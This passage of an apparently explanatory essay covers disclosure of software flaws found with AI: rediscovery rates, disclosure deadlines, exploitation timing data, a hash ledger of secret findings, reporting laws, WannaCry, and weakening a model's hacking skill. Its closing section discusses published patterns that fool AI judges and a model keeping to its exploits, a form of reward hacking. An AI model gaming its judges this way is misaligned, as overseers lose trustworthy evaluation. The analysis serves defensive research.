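At the rates researchers estimated in 2017, a shorter deadline would prevent few rediscoveries. If outsiders find 5.7% of flaws in a year, they find about 1.4% in 90 days and 0.5% in 30. At 20% a year, the figures are 5.4% and 1.8%. Publishing an unfixed flaw after 30 days would give it to every attacker to avoid a risk of a few percent. But if AI has raised the 90-day rate to 50%, about 21% would be rediscovered in the first 30 days, and a faster fix would protect many more people.

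The benefit therefore depends on the rediscovery rate and how many maintainers actually speed up. Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change could lead them to fix its bugs ahead of more dangerous ones, or to give up on the deadlines, so Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. Anthropic is making its change in a single step, although many of the maintainers it reports to are volunteers who already have too many reports. It offers them free scanning and suggested patches, and will agree on a pace with them before sending a large batch.

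Only Anthropic sets its deadline by severity. Silvanovich objects that severity doesn't affect whether an attacker will discover a flaw. Severity does seem related to whether attackers use a flaw, though. In data from Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard built from catalogues of exploited flaws, attackers used about 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 0.92% of those rated high. Still, 61% of the flaws they used were rated below critical. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, who can gain 15 days by rating a flaw lower.

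### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Published estimates of the time from disclosure to attack vary widely. Mayoral-Vilches cites a collection of 3,549 flaws paired with exploits, in which the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If the flaws are grouped by the year they became public, the method produces part of that fall, because by mid-2026 nobody could have observed a two-year delay for a flaw published in 2025.

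Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, checked where such dates come from. They examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation up to November 3, 2026. For 64% of the dated cases, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Another 23% were first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. In their first measurement, 40% of the supposed attack dates were the days somebody published exploit code. Correcting this error cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

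The final data exclude days on which catalogues added large batches of flaws. In these data, evidence of exploitation came after disclosure for 2,389 flaws and before it for 69. The median delay for the 2,389 was 298 days, but a quarter had evidence within 28 days. Catalogues list a flaw after somebody has seen an attack, so the real delays are shorter by an unknown amount, and 298 days is not a reliable typical figure. It is safer to conclude that a substantial share of the flaws attackers eventually exploit are attacked within a month of disclosure.

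Fixes are even harder to date, since only 590 of the 3,758 flaws had a dated patch. In 59 cases the patch clearly came after the first evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. But many of those patches came from companies that distribute the software, so the original fix may have come earlier.

Disclosure can also increase the number of attacks on a flaw that a few attackers already know. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite 2012 research in which Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. This increase is a reason to keep a flaw private until users can protect themselves, but not indefinitely, because attackers may already be using it.

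### A public ledger of secret findings

Before it can publish a finding, Anthropic commits to the finding's text with a hash. A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. The same document always produces the same string, but changing one character changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a second document that produces the same string.

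Anthropic uses the SHA-3-512 function to hash a document that contains the project, the flaw's location and type, the severity ratings, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. The document includes only a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can later publish the document without releasing that file. The detail in the document helps keep the finding secret, because if it held only a project's name and a type of flaw, anyone could hash every plausible combination until one matched.

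The public ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery after it tells the maintainer, then adds the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the original document, compute its hash and compare that with the hash on the ledger.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This warns companies that build on the product that a patch should be coming. It also tells attackers which product to search, which helps them more now that searching takes little effort. Anthropic's hashes avoid this risk but give users no early warning.

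A ledger like this lets a forecaster record a dated prediction that stays hidden from attackers and can't be rewritten later. The maintainer still learns of each flaw, though, and can patch it before the prediction comes true.

The dates are weaker evidence than the text. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An independently saved copy of the ledger would prove that a hash existed by a certain day, but the date printed beside the hash doesn't.

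A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it first. Garrity noticed several entries where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The security company AISLE had found and fixed one flaw, in the encryption software OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it.

A forecaster who can choose which commitments to open could also seem more accurate than they are, by committing to a thousand guesses and revealing only the ten that came true. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can at least count the unopened ones. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders can never learn what the finding was.

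The documents contain no estimate of how likely anyone is to exploit each flaw. The ledger can therefore support claims about what Anthropic had found by some date, but not predictions about which of those flaws attackers will exploit.

### Laws that require reports

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As Mayoral-Vilches notes, a newly discovered flaw generally doesn't have to be reported, so the requirement would not cover an agent's list of unused exploits.

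This trigger is the best argument for the law because attackers already have the flaw. Reporting it therefore reveals less to attackers than an ordinary disclosure would, and the authorities can warn other users while the attacks are still going on. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists objected that many government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws. Spies could steal the list, or a government could use it for surveillance. The final law reduces this danger by asking first for general information instead of a working exploit, and by letting the response team delay passing on a sensitive report.

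Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI security tools, expects the trigger to become meaningless as automated attacks become constant. That hasn't happened in the recorded data, where fewer than 1% of the 418,263 flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database had evidence of exploitation. Many attacks go unseen, so the true share is higher, but known exploitation is still unusual enough to be worth reporting.

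China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* (2021) go further. Article 7 requires a company that makes or supplies a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Article 9 restricts publishing a flaw before a fix is available and bans releasing tools designed to exploit flaws. It also bars people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

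A ministry that hears of every flaw early can press companies for fixes and warn operators of essential services, and the limits on publication keep criminals from getting working exploits. But the state also regularly learns of flaws that others can't yet defend against, including some in products used worldwide. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) suggested that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by attackers based in China. The timing fits, but a rise in the rule's first year can't show that the rule caused it.

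### Flaws that governments keep

The United States government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. Under the public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a board of officials from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian agencies considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could gain from it. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding need for secrecy, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board, for example because of agreements with foreign partners.

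The government may be able to use a flaw to watch a terrorist group or a weapons programme that it can't observe any other way. If nobody else would have found the flaw, keeping it secret adds little danger for other users. That argument gets weaker with time. At a constant rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about a quarter of retained flaws within five years. At 20%, they would find about two-thirds. If AI has raised the rate, the board should be more willing to disclose.

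An organization that keeps a flaw secret also risks having it stolen. The US National Security Agency had an exploit, EternalBlue, for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other tools and published it on April 14, 2017. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 34% of the health service's hospital and care organisations, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017).

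Microsoft had released a patch on March 14, a month before the leak and 59 days before the attack. Earlier disclosure would have given people more time to install it, but many machines were still unpatched when the attack began. The leak was especially harmful because it contained a finished exploit, so WannaCry's makers didn't have to build one. A company that stores thousands of AI-found flaws faces a similar risk and can reduce the damage from a theft by deleting working exploits it no longer needs.

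### Making the tools less dangerous

Developers can also limit who uses a capable model, or what the model can do. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives vetted security professionals access with fewer safeguards. These limits stop working once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without filters or applying for access.

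The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of the skill comes from a general ability to read and write code.

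Unlike a filter, this change stays with the weights when somebody downloads them. But other people can train the model on the missing material, and the model also becomes less useful to defenders who search their own code with it. The score also doesn't show whether the model now fails the tasks that would matter most in an attack.

### Publishing the weaknesses of AI judges

Lyu and colleagues faced a milder version of the same choice when they published which patterns fool which AI judges, including their code and seven judges' acceptance rates for 14 patterns. They acknowledge that this could help someone cheat on a test that uses such a judge. But they believe openness keeps the weaknesses known and testable, and lets developers check a judge before training a model against it.

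All 14 patterns had already appeared in earlier papers, and anyone can download the judges and try a pattern on them. The new information is mainly which pattern works best on which judge. Withholding it would have delayed a cheater by a few hours and left developers without a ready-made check. A private report with a deadline would have helped less than it does for ordinary software, because people who have already downloaded a judge may never replace it.

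A model trained on papers that describe the patterns might also learn them and become more likely to produce them. There is little evidence on how large this effect is, though EleutherAI's model kept to its usual exploits after training on documents that described others. Concerned developers can leave such papers out of the training data and still use the published results to test their judges.
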